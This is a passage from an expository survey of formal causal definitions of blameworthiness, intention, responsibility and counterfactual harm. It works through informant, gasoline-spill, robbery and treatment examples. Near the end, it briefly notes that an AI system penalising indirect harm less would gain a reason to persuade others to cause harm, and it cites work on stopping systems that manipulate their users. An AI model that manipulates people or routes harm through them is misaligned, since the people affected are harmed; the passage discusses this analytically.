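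Another option is to use beliefs after the event. Suppose that spraying a field with insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, and that a cold costs him $300. Before anyone is ill, the spraying costs him 0.10 × $300 = $30 on average. Once he has caught a cold, the probability that he would not have caught it without the spraying is 0.10/0.30, or 1/3. Chockler and Halpern suggest that the damage is then 1/3 × $300 = $100.

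The informant's blame is likewise the probability that the man attacks only if told, which was 29 to 30 per cent before the attack and about 97 per cent or more after it. Hart and Honoré note that different legal theories have used the beliefs the agent had before acting, those she should have had, and those she has afterwards.

### Blameworthiness and the cost of doing otherwise

Chockler and Halpern's blame does not take into account what it would have cost the agent to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add this. They start with the difference that an act a makes to the probability of an outcome φ, compared with an alternative a′:

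δ = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)).

They then discount this difference by how much more the alternative would have cost. If c(a) is the expected cost of an act, the blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

The modeller chooses N, a number larger than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less cost matters. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value the formula gives for any alternative.

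For the informant, δ = 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. If silence would have cost her no more than talking, her blameworthiness is 0.29. Suppose instead that the man threatened her, so that silence would have cost 60 units more, and let N be 100. Her blameworthiness is then

0.29 × (100 − 60)/100 = 0.116.

With N = 1,000 it would be about 0.273. She might also have had a third option, such as giving a false address. If this would have cost 20 units more than telling the truth and left a probability of 0.05 that the man would find his victim, the formula with N = 100 gives (0.30 − 0.05) × 80/100 = 0.20. This is also her overall blameworthiness, because she had a less costly way to prevent most of the danger.

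The cost in this formula is the informant's own. Whether the attacker was free matters only through the two probabilities, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that they ignore the problem of free will and assume that agents always have choices. The probability difference δ also differs slightly from Chockler and Halpern's blame. The tip would have stopped a man who attacks only if *not* told, so δ subtracts the probability of that type, and blame does not.

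The first actor's blameworthiness can fall to 0 if someone else would have done the same thing. If the informant is certain that a second informant would talk in her place, the attack is equally likely whatever she does, so δ = 0. In a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Jones is certain that Black would have succeeded, he has no blameworthiness for the death, even though he caused it and intended it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this result reasonable, but add that in practice nobody could be that certain.

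### Wanting the attack and expecting it

Blameworthiness does not distinguish an informant who hopes for the attack from one who regrets it but talks anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a separate definition of intention for this. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if she would have no further reason to act were that outcome guaranteed to turn out as her act would make it, because some alternative would then be at least as good for her. If she acts for several reasons, she intends to affect the smallest set of outcomes that would remove her motive if all of them were guaranteed in this way. To intend a particular result, she must also consider it possible and prefer it to the other possible results.

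Consider three informants who are certain that the man will attack if and only if they talk. Each loses 1 unit of utility by talking. The first hates the victim and gains 10 units from the harm. The second sells the address for a payment worth 10 units, but loses 3 units if the victim suffers harm. The third has the same preferences as the second, but gets the payment only if the victim suffers harm.

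| Informant | Utility of talking | Utility of silence | Utility of silence if the harm happens anyway | Intends the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hates the victim | 9 | 0 | 10 | yes |
| sells the address | 6 | 0 | −3 | no |
| gets payment for the harm | 6 | 0 | 7 | yes |

The first informant would happily stay silent if the victim were going to suffer anyway. The second would still talk unless someone guaranteed her the payment, so she intends only the payment. The third regrets the harm but intends it as a means to the payment.

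This last verdict depends on the choice of variables. If the attack and the injury are separate variables and the payment depends on the attack, the third informant intends the attack but not the injury. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in a version of the trolley problem in which hitting a man on a side track stops the trolley. The person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit the man in a model that separates the collision from his death, but intends his death in a model that does not.

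Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, identify two faults in the last step of this definition, from intending to affect a variable to intending a particular result. Under it, an agent can intend a result she cannot influence, and she can fail to intend the result she acted for if a better one was possible. They instead fix the outcome only in the circumstances where securing it gave the agent a reason to act. In one of their examples, which resembles the tip-off, a spy sends an enemy's submarines false signals that lead them into a minefield. The spy intentionally causes them to go there, although others steer them. If a signal does not arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, the spy does not intentionally cause this. Likewise, an informant who wants an attack does not intentionally cause it if she knows the man would have attacked anyway.

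Under this definition, an agent who intentionally causes an outcome is always an actual cause of it in her own model of the world. The definition allows only one decision per model, so the choices of anyone who responds to the agent must appear as ordinary variables.

Ward and colleagues capture what lawyers call direct intent, which requires the agent to want the result. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain. The informant who sells the address has no direct intent to harm, but if she is sure the attack will follow, she has indirect intent.

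A definition of intention could distinguish malicious Bob, who intends the fire, from careless Bob, who does not. This distinction is absent from the equations, but Hart and Honoré's rule requires such an intention in the second agent. However, neither paper allows one agent's intention to reduce another's causal role or blameworthiness, so Bob's malice counts against him but does not help Anne.

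### Dividing blame between two agents

Individual blameworthiness can be too low when many people contribute to a harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen whose lake will lose all its fish if ten or more overfish. Each expects many others to overfish, so he thinks his own choice will make almost no difference. They all overfish and the fish die out. No individual is very blameworthy, although the group could have prevented the loss.

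Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with the blameworthiness of a group. They use the same formula as before, but compare what happened with what the group's members could have brought about by coordinating, and reduce the blame according to how burdensome coordinating would have been. If the fishermen cannot coordinate because they share no language, the group's blameworthiness is low. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that gives each person their average marginal contribution over every order in which the members could join the group. It is the only rule that distributes all of the blame, does not depend on people's names, and never gives someone a smaller share when their marginal contributions increase.

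With two people the calculation is short. Let g stand for the blameworthiness of a group. Anne's share is

½ × g(Anne) + ½ × [g(Anne and Bob) − g(Bob)].

Suppose an observer is certain that Anne and Bob will both act and that the fire will follow, and that either could have refrained at no cost. Either of them alone could have prevented the fire, so all three values of g are 1. Anne's share is ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½, and so is Bob's, a split between successive causes that the degree of responsibility could not produce.

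Bob's freedom can now affect Anne's share. Suppose N = 100 and a gang has threatened Bob, so that refraining would have cost him 80 units. Then g(Bob) is 0.2, while the other two values are still 1 because Anne could have prevented the fire at no cost. Her share is ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.9, and Bob's is 0.1. Without the threat, Anne's share would drop to 0.5. Hart and Honoré also excuse the first actor only when the second acts without duress, but in that case they would reduce the first actor's share to zero.

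The resemblance is limited. Careless Bob could also have kept his cigarette at no cost, so Anne's share is ½ in his case too. If malicious Bob would find it painful to give up his fire, and we count that pain as a cost, his malice increases Anne's share. Friedenberg and Halpern allow society's view of the costs to replace the agent's own, which could avoid this result. The measure also treats a briber like someone who provides an opportunity, since either, acting alone, could have prevented the harm.

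With the probabilities from the tip-off and no costs, g is 0.29 for the informant, 0.30 for the attacker and 0.30 for the two together. The informant's share is 0.145. The attacker's is slightly larger, at 0.155, because he might have attacked without the tip.

Friedenberg and Halpern limit their account to one action per agent, which is enough for these stories. They cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the Shapley value to tort cases where the damage each person does depends on what earlier people did. Ferey and Dehez found that the results agreed well with some past decisions. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a different way to divide responsibility among the parties who build and deploy an AI system. Each party's share depends on its causal contribution and on what it could reasonably foresee, and any remainder goes to institutions. A developer whose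 contribution to a harm was foreseeable would still bear a share, even if other parties came later in the chain.

### Beckers's definition of moral responsibility

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, gives a yes-or-no definition of responsibility. An agent is responsible for an outcome if she had control over her action, the action caused the outcome, and she believed that she could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Beckers assumes that the control condition is met, which for an AI system he takes to mean that its program ran correctly. The condition applies only to the agent being judged, so Anne's responsibility depends on her control over the spill, not on Bob's control over his throw.

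For the causal condition, Beckers applies Wright's NESS test to each link in a chain of events. Beckers also requires an alternative act that would not have caused the outcome along the same path or any part of it. Every but-for cause meets the causal condition, so Anne's spill is a cause whatever Bob is like.

The epistemic condition has two parts, and meeting either is enough:

- The agent believes that another action would have made the outcome less likely.
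- The agent believes that another action would have left the outcome equally likely, but would have been less likely to cause it.

Anne meets the first part even if she thinks the probability that someone will throw a flame is only 0.02, since she knows there would be no gasoline fire without her spill. The informant meets it because staying silent would have reduced the probability of attack from 0.30 to 0.01.

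The second part deals with agents who think the harm is certain. If only the probability of the outcome mattered, two assassins who each expect the other to shoot would both escape responsibility, which Beckers considers unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to the informant who knows that a second informant would talk in her place. Her silence would not make the victim safer, but it would keep her from being a cause of the harm. She is therefore responsible if she talks, even though her blameworthiness is 0 under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition.

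Beckers gives priority to the probability of the outcome because of a case with a bomb and two switches, either of which is enough to set it off. An assassin who controls the second switch believes there is a probability of 0.6 that someone will turn on the first. Turning on the second switch raises the probability of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. But because of how the detonators are wired, it lowers from 0.6 to 0.4 the probability that his choice will cause the explosion. A rule based only on the probability of causing the explosion would excuse him.

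Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which compares the act with the alternative that makes the outcome least likely. If several alternatives do so equally, the comparison is with the one least likely to cause the outcome. The degree is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it, where α is a weight chosen by the modeller. If the probability that someone throws a flame is 0.02, Anne's degree is 0.02 + 0.02α. If she knows that Bob will throw his cigarette, it is 1 + α. As with Chockler and Halpern's blame, a free act that she can fully predict does not reduce her degree of responsibility.

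A second agent can relieve the first of responsibility by declining to act. In Beckers's variant of the loaded-gun case, one man loads a second man's gun, the second decides not to shoot, and a third shoots the prisoner only because the second did not. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, loading the gun is part of a cause of the death, together with the second man's decision not to shoot. Beckers holds instead that the loading is not a cause, because nobody fired that gun and the loading is not a necessary member of any set of actual events that suffices for the death. The man who loaded it is therefore not responsible for the death, even if he was convinced that the second man would shoot. He would also not be responsible if the second man had tried to shoot and the gun had jammed.

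## Harm compared with a default action, and paths through other agents

Unlike measures of responsibility and blame, which concern the person who acts, definitions of harm start from how the victim fares. On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this idea into a formula for structural causal models. The basic formula assigns the informant almost all of the harm from the attack, however freely the attacker acted. An extended version lets a modeller leave out effects that pass through other people's decisions. This breaks some causal chains, but it also leaves out the harm a briber causes through the person bribed, and it doesn't change the result in Anne's case.

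### The definition

The formula needs a causal model, a utility function that scores how well the affected person fares, and a default action with which to compare what the agent did. Let *a* be the action taken and *y* what followed, let *ā* be the default action, and let *y\** be an outcome that might have followed from the default. The harm is

h = Σ P(*y\** under *ā*, given *a* and *y*) × max(0, U(*ā*, *y\**) − U(*a*, *y*)),

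where the sum covers every possible *y\**.

To calculate harm this way, one first uses what actually happened to work out which values of the exogenous variables are still possible and how probable each is. One then intervenes to replace the action with the default, and uses the equations to find the outcome for each of those values. The harm is the average loss of utility, counting 0 wherever the default would have been no better, so possible gains do not cancel possible losses. Benefit is calculated in the same way, but counting only the gains.

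The expected harm of an action is the average of h over its possible outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

A disease that kills half of untreated patients illustrates the formula. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, who are allergic to it. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent. When the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. In the model, half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The treatments differ in harm despite their equal survival rates because harm depends on what would have happened to the same patient without treatment.

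### The tip-off and the spill

In the tip-off example, if the informant's default is silence and the victim's utility is 1 if unhurt and 0 if hurt, the expected harm of talking is the probability that the man would attack if told but not otherwise. Given the earlier probabilities of attack (0.30 with the tip and 0.01 without it), this is between 0.29 and 0.30.

If the informant talks and the man attacks, the harm is the probability of this type given the attack, which is about 0.97 to 1. If she talks and he does not attack, the harm is 0.

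Talking also has a small possible benefit, since there is a probability between 0 and 0.01 that the man is the type who attacks only if *not* told. Whatever the exact probability, expected benefit minus expected harm is −0.29, which is the victim's expected utility if the informant talks (0.70) minus that if the informant is silent (0.99).

The attacker's freedom does not reduce any of these numbers. It could affect them only by changing the probabilities, which can be the same for a free attacker and a coerced one. If the attacker's default is not attacking, the harm he causes is 1. The harms he and the informant cause add up to almost 2, because the formula compares each person's act with an alternative and does not divide a fixed total between them.

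Suppose Anne's default action is not spilling, and utility is 1 without a fire and 0 with one. There is no fire without the spill, so the harm attributed to her is 1 whether Bob is careless or malicious.

Richens and colleagues sort the other variables in a model into context variables, which the action cannot affect, and outcome variables, which it can. Bob's throw is a context variable in the three-variable gasoline model, and the attack is an outcome variable in the tip-off. This division matches the distinction between opportunity and inducement, but the basic formula does not use it and treats the second agent in both cases as part of the first agent's environment.

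### What behaviour reveals about expected harm

The range from 0.29 to 0.30 also limits what an outsider can learn about an agent's beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that chooses its actions using an internal causal model. They call the system grounded if this model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each decision. An observer who knows these probabilities still does not know the equations behind them, and the expected harm depends on the equations.

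Suppose that the victim is unhurt with probability *p* under the default and *q* under the action. Then the expected harm is at least max(0, *p* − *q*) and at most min(*p*, 1 − *q*). For the tip-off, *p* = 0.99 and *q* = 0.70, which gives 0.29 to 0.30 again. Bellot and colleagues print a different formula in their theorem. It would give 0.69 to 0.70, which is the range for the probability that the victim is unhurt whether or not the informant talks. In their proof, they correctly identify expected harm as the probability that the victim would be unhurt under the default and hurt under the action, and the bounds given here are for that probability.

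An observer could therefore conclude that a grounded AI system in the informant's position expected its tip to cause harm of between about 0.29 and 0.30. The range is narrow only because the man rarely attacks without a tip. For either of the two medical treatments, *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8, so the expected harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2. A grounded system that prescribed treatment 2 might believe that the treatment never killed anyone who would have lived without it, or that every patient who died after receiving it would otherwise have lived.

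When the causal model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound on the harm in place of the harm. A cautious informant would then put her expected harm at 0.30. These bounds are on the total harm and do not separate out the part that the system expects to pass through someone else's decision.

### Choosing the default

The default action is not always to do nothing. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice does not give Bob a set of golf clubs that would have made him happy. If she owes him nothing, the natural default is not to give him the clubs, and the harm she causes is 0 because she took the default action. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the natural default is to hand them over, and the harm she causes is 1.

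The choice of default also separates the neighbour who answers a polite question from the clerk who reveals a confidential address. If answering is the neighbour's default, her harm is 0. If silence is the clerk's default, her harm after the attack is 0.97 to 1. The default can also be a random choice between actions. If people in the neighbour's position answer such questions half the time and we make that the default, her harm after the attack is about 0.48 to 0.5.

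These results resemble those of the normality ordering, but Richens and colleagues insist that a default is only a baseline, and that choosing it does not imply the action is morally acceptable. A doctor might follow the standard guidelines and give treatment 2 to a patient who then dies of an allergic reaction. The treatment is normal for this doctor, yet someone who asks whether it harmed the patient usually wants a comparison with no treatment. Likewise, the neighbour's harm is as large as the clerk's when we measure it against silence. On this view, "Did she harm the victim?" has no definite answer until someone specifies the alternative. The attacker's conduct has no bearing on the choice of default, so that choice cannot express a rule about his freedom.

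Comparisons between actions can be inconsistent without a common baseline. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) give an example with three tuberculosis treatments. B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. An informant who could talk, stay silent or give a false address might face the same problem if she compared her options in pairs. Measuring every option against the same default avoids this problem, because each option then has a single harm value. Sawant and Stensrud instead define harm by expected utility, which always gives a consistent ranking. But if only survival matters, their approach would rank Richens and colleagues' two treatments as equally harmful.

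*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two actions without treating either as a fixed default. It measures how often the action that is better on average gives an individual a worse result than the other would have. In the tip-off example, silence is better on average, so the measure is the probability that silence turns out worse than the tip-off would have. That probability is between 0 and 0.01.

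### Leaving out some of the paths

An act can affect a person in several ways at once. Path-specific harm, the general definition in Richens and colleagues' appendix, measures the harm done through some of these ways and not others. In a diagram of the model, an arrow, or edge, runs from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. A path is a series of edges leading from the action to the outcome.

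The modeller chooses which edges to keep and blocks the rest. As before, the modeller infers the exogenous variables from what happened and sets the action to its default. The modeller then computes each later variable from its usual equation, using the counterfactual values of parents connected by kept edges and the actual values of parents connected by blocked edges. The harm is again the loss of utility compared with the resulting outcome. If the modeller keeps every edge, this equals the total harm given by the basic formula.

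The Halpern–Pearl definition of actual cause holds variables fixed, but blocking an edge is more selective. If a variable affects two others, a modeller can pass its new value to one and its old value to the other.

Richens and colleagues use path-specific harm for a robbery in which Alice takes Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have taken them. Let R₁ be 1 if Alice robs Bob, R₂ be 1 if Eve does, and C be 1 if Bob still has his clubs. The equations are

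R₂ = 1 − R₁ and C = 1 − max(R₁, R₂).

In the actual case, Alice robs Bob (R₁ = 1), Eve does not (R₂ = 0), and Bob loses his clubs (C = 0). If Alice does not rob Bob, Eve does, so he loses his clubs anyway and the total harm is 0. Blocking the edge from Alice's robbery to Eve's keeps R₁ = 1 in Eve's equation even when Alice does not rob Bob, so R₂ stays at 0. Bob then keeps his clubs (C = 1), and the harm Alice causes is 1.

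Blocking can also stop a second agent's kindness from cancelling a harm. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. Bob is no worse off overall, so the total harm is 0. If we block the edge from the theft to Eve's gift, Bob keeps his money and still receives the gift in the counterfactual, so the harm Alice caused is the full amount she stole.

### One model, two verdicts

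Richens and colleagues also discuss two stories in which an act prevents something worse, a kind of case they take from the philosophers Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg. In the first, Bob has $2. Alice, a thief, notices that Eve, a more skilful thief, is about to steal all of it. Alice steals $1 first, after which Eve can no longer rob him. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve, so she shoots Bob, giving him a painless death.

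Both stories fit the same equations. In a slightly simplified version of the model, R₁ is 1 if Alice acts and R₂ is 1 if Eve acts, with R₂ = 1 − R₁ as before. Bob's utility is 2 if neither acts, 1 if Alice acts, and 0 if only Eve acts.

| Situation | Alice acts (R₁) | Eve acts (R₂) | Bob's utility | Harm by Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| default, with all edges kept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
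| default, with the edge from Alice to Eve blocked | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Alice the thief seems to have harmed Bob, while Alice the shooter seems not to have. Richens and colleagues therefore measure the theft by its path-specific harm, which is 1, and the shooting by its total harm, which is 0. They justify the difference by Alice's reason for shooting, which was to prevent Eve from torturing Bob. Alice the thief also acted because Eve was there, but only to get to the money first.

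As with careless and malicious Bob, the equations alone cannot separate the two cases. The modeller has to separate them by choosing which paths to count, guided by what Alice was trying to do. If a friend of Bob's had taken the $1 to save him from losing $2, the total harm would presumably be the one to use. Richens and colleagues accept that the definition does not settle this choice. They consider "Did Alice harm Bob?" ambiguous, since shooting someone is harmful in itself even when it spares him something worse.

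A path can be left out for reasons other than Alice's intention. In a badly designed drug trial, patients who get no treatment might receive extra care instead. Someone who wants to know how well the drug itself works would exclude the path from the treatment to the extra care, although nobody in the trial intends anything by it.

### Excluding the second agent's decision

Richens and colleagues come closest to a general rule about other people's choices in a remark on measuring how harmful an act is in itself. For that purpose, they restrict the analysis to paths "not mediated by the actions of other agents". This restriction looks like a natural candidate for a test of whether a later act breaks a causal chain, though they do not propose it as one. Neither the tip-off nor the gasoline story appears in their paper, so the results below are calculations from their definition.

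In the tip-off example, K = min(T, M) and H = K, and all four variables are 1. If the edge from the tip to the attack is blocked and the tip is set to its default of 0, the equation for the attack still uses T = 1. So K = min(1, 1) = 1, and the victim is hurt as before. The harm attributed to the informant therefore falls from 1 to 0. In a probabilistic model, it is 0 for every response type the man might have, because he behaves the same way in the counterfactual world as in the actual one.

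The informant's harm would be 0 even if she wanted the attack and chose the man for his violence. It would also be 0 if she had bribed him, since a bribe affects the victim only through the decision of the person who takes it. The second agent does not have to act freely or know what he is doing. The informant's harm would still be 0 if she had threatened to kill the man unless he attacked. The spy who lures submarines into a minefield with false signals would also have a harm of 0, because other people steer the submarines.

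In the three-variable model, Anne's spill has no influence on Bob, so there is no edge between them to block. If Bob throws his cigarette only because he sees gasoline, his equation is B = A, and we can block the edge from the spill to the throw. With that edge blocked, Bob still throws under do(A = 0), because his equation still uses A = 1. But the equation for the fire uses the new value of A, so F = min(0, 1) = 0. There is no fire, and Anne's harm is still 1.

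Halpern and Hitchcock's six-variable model gives the same result. When the edge from the spill to the throw is blocked, Bob throws in both versions of the story, and nothing burns in either. Anne's harm is 1 because the gasoline fuels the fire directly.

| Case | Total harm by the first agent | Harm with paths through the second agent excluded | Does Hart and Honoré's rule break the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
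| Anne, with careless Bob | 1 | 1 | no |
| Anne, with malicious Bob | 1 | 1 | yes |
| tip to a man already hostile | 1 | 0 | yes, if the tip is only an opportunity |
| bribe to attack | 1 | 0 | no |

The exclusion therefore breaks the chain in inducement cases and leaves it intact in opportunity cases, which is close to the reverse of what Hart and Honoré wanted. It also removes credit for good influence. A negotiator who persuades a gunman to surrender helps his hostages only through his decision, so her benefit to them is 0 as well.

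When several other people are involved, the result depends on whose decisions the modeller excludes. If a second informant is ready to talk, the first informant's total harm is 0 because the man would have got the address anyway. Blocking only the edge from the first informant to the second raises the harm to 1, as in the robbery. Also blocking the edge from the first tip to the attack brings it back to 0. Alice's robbery does not have this problem because she takes the clubs from Bob herself.

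The description of the second agent's act matters too. Suppose B stood for "Bob sets fire to the gasoline" instead of "Bob throws his cigarette". Bob can set fire to the gasoline only if there is some, so the equations would be B = A and F = B. The spill would then affect the fire only through Bob's act, and blocking the edge from A to B would reduce Anne's harm to 0. But in the counterfactual world, Bob would be setting fire to gasoline that nobody had spilled, which is a good reason to reject these variables.

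Suppose instead that the hostile man goes looking for his victim in any case, and the tip only determines whether he succeeds. Let S be 1 if he sets out, with S = M and H = min(T, S). The victim is hurt in the same cases as in the earlier model. But the tip no longer influences the man's decision, so excluding paths through that decision leaves the harm caused by the informant at 1. This would be the natural model for a burglar already standing at a safe when someone tells him the combination.

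A modeller could get closer to the legal rule by excluding a path only when the second agent acts freely. The informant's harm would then be 0 with a free attacker and 1 with an attacker under threat, as the rule requires if the tip is only an opportunity. Bribes would need an exception, because a person who takes a bribe can act freely, and the briber would still be assigned no harm. Anne's case would need a different change. In the three-variable model, the only edge whose blocking reduces her harm is the one from the spill to the fire. With that edge blocked, the equation for the fire still receives A = 1, the fire burns, and her harm is 0. But this edge represents gasoline burning, not a decision by Bob. The definition allows a modeller to block it whenever Bob is malicious, but the only reason to do so would be to match the legal rule.

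### Giving indirect harm less weight

Harm through other agents could also count for less without being excluded. Richens and colleagues propose that an AI system should maximise utility minus λ times harm, where λ measures its aversion to causing harm. Such a system accepts one more unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ more units of expected benefit. They prove that, under mild conditions, no objective that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome can replace this penalty, because every such objective favours a needlessly harmful action after some change in the environment.

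They suggest that λ could differ between paths, with a higher value for direct harm than for harm that passes through other agents' actions. If λ is 10 for direct harm and 1 for indirect harm, the tip's expected harm of about 0.3 carries a penalty of about 0.3, while an act that directly caused the same expected harm would carry a penalty of about 3.

This weakens the chain in the same cases where exclusion breaks it. Bribes and threats get the lower penalty along with tips, and Anne's spill gets the full penalty. A system with these weights would have a reason to persuade someone else to do harm rather than do it directly, if the results were otherwise the same.

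Richens and colleagues compare their approach with path-specific objectives, a proposal by Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt for systems that might manipulate their users. An action can earn good feedback because it serves the user well, or because it changes what the user wants. Farquhar and colleagues exclude the second path from the objective, so the system gains nothing by manipulation. Excluding a path from a penalty for harm has the opposite effect, because the system then isn't penalized for harm it does by manipulating someone.

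## Harm as causing an outcome below a default utility

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies the default to the victim's well-being instead of the agent's action. Roughly, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome that leaves them below a default level of utility. Under this definition, both agents harm the victim in each of our two stories. The default cannot break the causal chain between the agents, because it applies to the outcome, which is the same whichever agent we are judging.

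### Three conditions

The model contains a variable O for the outcome, a utility function u that scores each outcome for the person affected, and a default utility d. The definition of harm uses a contrastive form of actual causation, which compares what happened with one particular alternative. If X = x and outcome o both happened, then X = x rather than X = x′ causes o rather than o′ if changing X to x′, possibly while holding other variables at their actual values, would produce o′. The other conditions are those of the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

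Let X = x and O = o be what actually happened. Then X = x harms the person if some alternative x′ and some outcome o′ satisfy two conditions:

- H1: u(o) < d.
- H2: X = x, as opposed to X = x′, causes o as opposed to o′, and o′ has the higher utility.

It *strictly* harms the person if the same alternative also satisfies a third:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that X = x′ would have produced with nothing else held fixed.

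H2 formalizes an account by the philosopher Thomas Bontly. Beckers and colleagues add H1 to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. In the United States, where waiters expect tips, a customer who leaves nothing puts the waiter below his default and harms him. The same customer only fails to benefit the waiter in a place where nobody expects a tip.

H1 would not be enough without H2. Suppose surgery can give a patient only temporary relief from a disease. After a successful operation he is still below the default of being healthy, but no alternative would have been better for him, so H2 fails and the surgeon has not harmed him.

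### Why the default cannot separate the two agents

In the tip-off story, let the victim's utility be 1 if unhurt and 0 if hurt, and let the default utility d be 1. H1 holds because 0 is less than 1. Under do(T = 0) there is no attack and the victim is unhurt, so H2 holds with nothing else held fixed, and H3 holds too. The informant therefore strictly harms the victim. By the same reasoning with do(K = 0), so does the attacker. In the gasoline story, Anne and Bob each strictly harm whoever suffers from the fire, whether Bob is careless or malicious.

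H1 refers only to the outcome and the default, so it gives the same result for every cause of that outcome. If d = 1, both the informant and the attacker harm the victim, and if d = 0, neither does. Beckers and colleagues allow the default to depend on the context, but this does not distinguish the two agents, because they act in the same context.

A default action gives the modeller more flexibility than a default utility. The modeller can set the neighbour's default to answering questions and the hostile man's default to not attacking, so that only the man causes harm. With a default utility, the neighbour who answers a polite question harms the victim just as much as the clerk who reveals a confidential address. Beckers and colleagues would not conclude that the neighbour did wrong, because they treat harm as morally neutral, since forest fires cause harm too, and leave wrongdoing to theories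 of blame.

The neighbour's ordinary answer could still fail to count as a harm because of H2, which needs a definition of actual cause. They use the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, but say that most of their account would work with others. If a modeller used Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ordering in H2, the answer would no longer be a cause of the injury and so would not be a harm, but Anne's spill would still be a cause and a harm.

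### Harm that prevents something worse

Harm and strict harm can differ only if there are at least three possible outcomes. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car, but its design allows the driver 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into a safety fence instead, which injures the driver. His utility is 0.5, compared with 0 if the cars had collided and 1 if he had escaped injury.

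If the car had not steered into the fence, and we hold fixed that no collision occurred, the driver would have been uninjured. With d = 1, H1 and H2 are therefore satisfied. If we do not hold that fact fixed, he would have suffered the collision, so H3 fails. The car therefore harmed him but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. The driver replies that he would have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him, so he and the manufacturer disagree about what a second agent, the driver, would have done. If alerting him was a real option and he is right about his skill, the car strictly harmed him.

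The definition also applies to the two stories in which Alice robs Bob before Eve can take more, or shoots him to spare him death by torture. Richens and colleagues find harm only in the theft, because they choose which paths to count based on Alice's reasons. With the default set at the best outcome, each act satisfies H1 and H2 but not H3, so each harms Bob without strictly harming him. The modeller does not need to consider Alice's reasons, but the definition does not distinguish the theft from the shooting.

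An agent can satisfy H3 even if her alternative would have been equally bad. Suppose a second informant would have talked if the first had stayed silent. We can satisfy H2 by holding the second informant's silence fixed. If we don't hold it fixed, the victim would have been hurt either way, but H3 requires only that the alternative be no worse. The first informant therefore strictly harms the victim, even though her silence would not have protected the victim.

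### How much harm each agent causes

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, a paper they later expanded, turn the definition into an amount. Relative to a contrast that satisfies the causal condition, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)).

The formula measures how far the utility of the actual outcome falls below the default utility or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. If several contrasts qualify, the modeller uses the one that gives the largest harm. If none qualifies, the harm is 0.

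Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, and the customary tip of $20 sets the default at 0.20. A diner with only $5 in her wallet leaves $1. The harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because the most she could have left was $5. If she had left all $5, the harm would have been 0.

In the tip-off, the informant and the attacker each cause a harm of min(1, 1) − 0 = 1. Anne and Bob also cause a harm of 1 each. The amounts differ only if the agents could have prevented different losses. Suppose the man was going to attack with a club, and a tip persuades him to use a knife instead, which lowers the victim's utility from 0.5 to 0. If one variable covers both weapons, the informant's harm is min(1, 0.5) − 0 = 0.5, while the attacker's is 1.

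| Story | Harm by first agent | Harm by second agent | Sum | Victim's loss from the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gasoline, with careless or malicious Bob | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| tip-off | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| tip that replaces a club with a knife | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The sum of the harms also grows with the number of links in the chain. In the six-variable gasoline model with malicious Bob, Anne's negligence, her spill, Bob's malice and his throw each cause a harm of 1, because each harm is a separate comparison and not a share of the loss. Beckers and colleagues add up the harm that one policy does to different people, which does not count any injury twice. A regulator who added up the harm that several companies did to the same person would count the same injury more than once.

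They define benefit separately, by replacing the single default with an interval. Outcomes below the interval can count as harm and outcomes above it as benefit. Oddly, this means that a negotiator who persuades a gunman to release his hostages prevents a harm but does not benefit the hostages if being safe lies within their default interval.

### Expected harm and the two treatments

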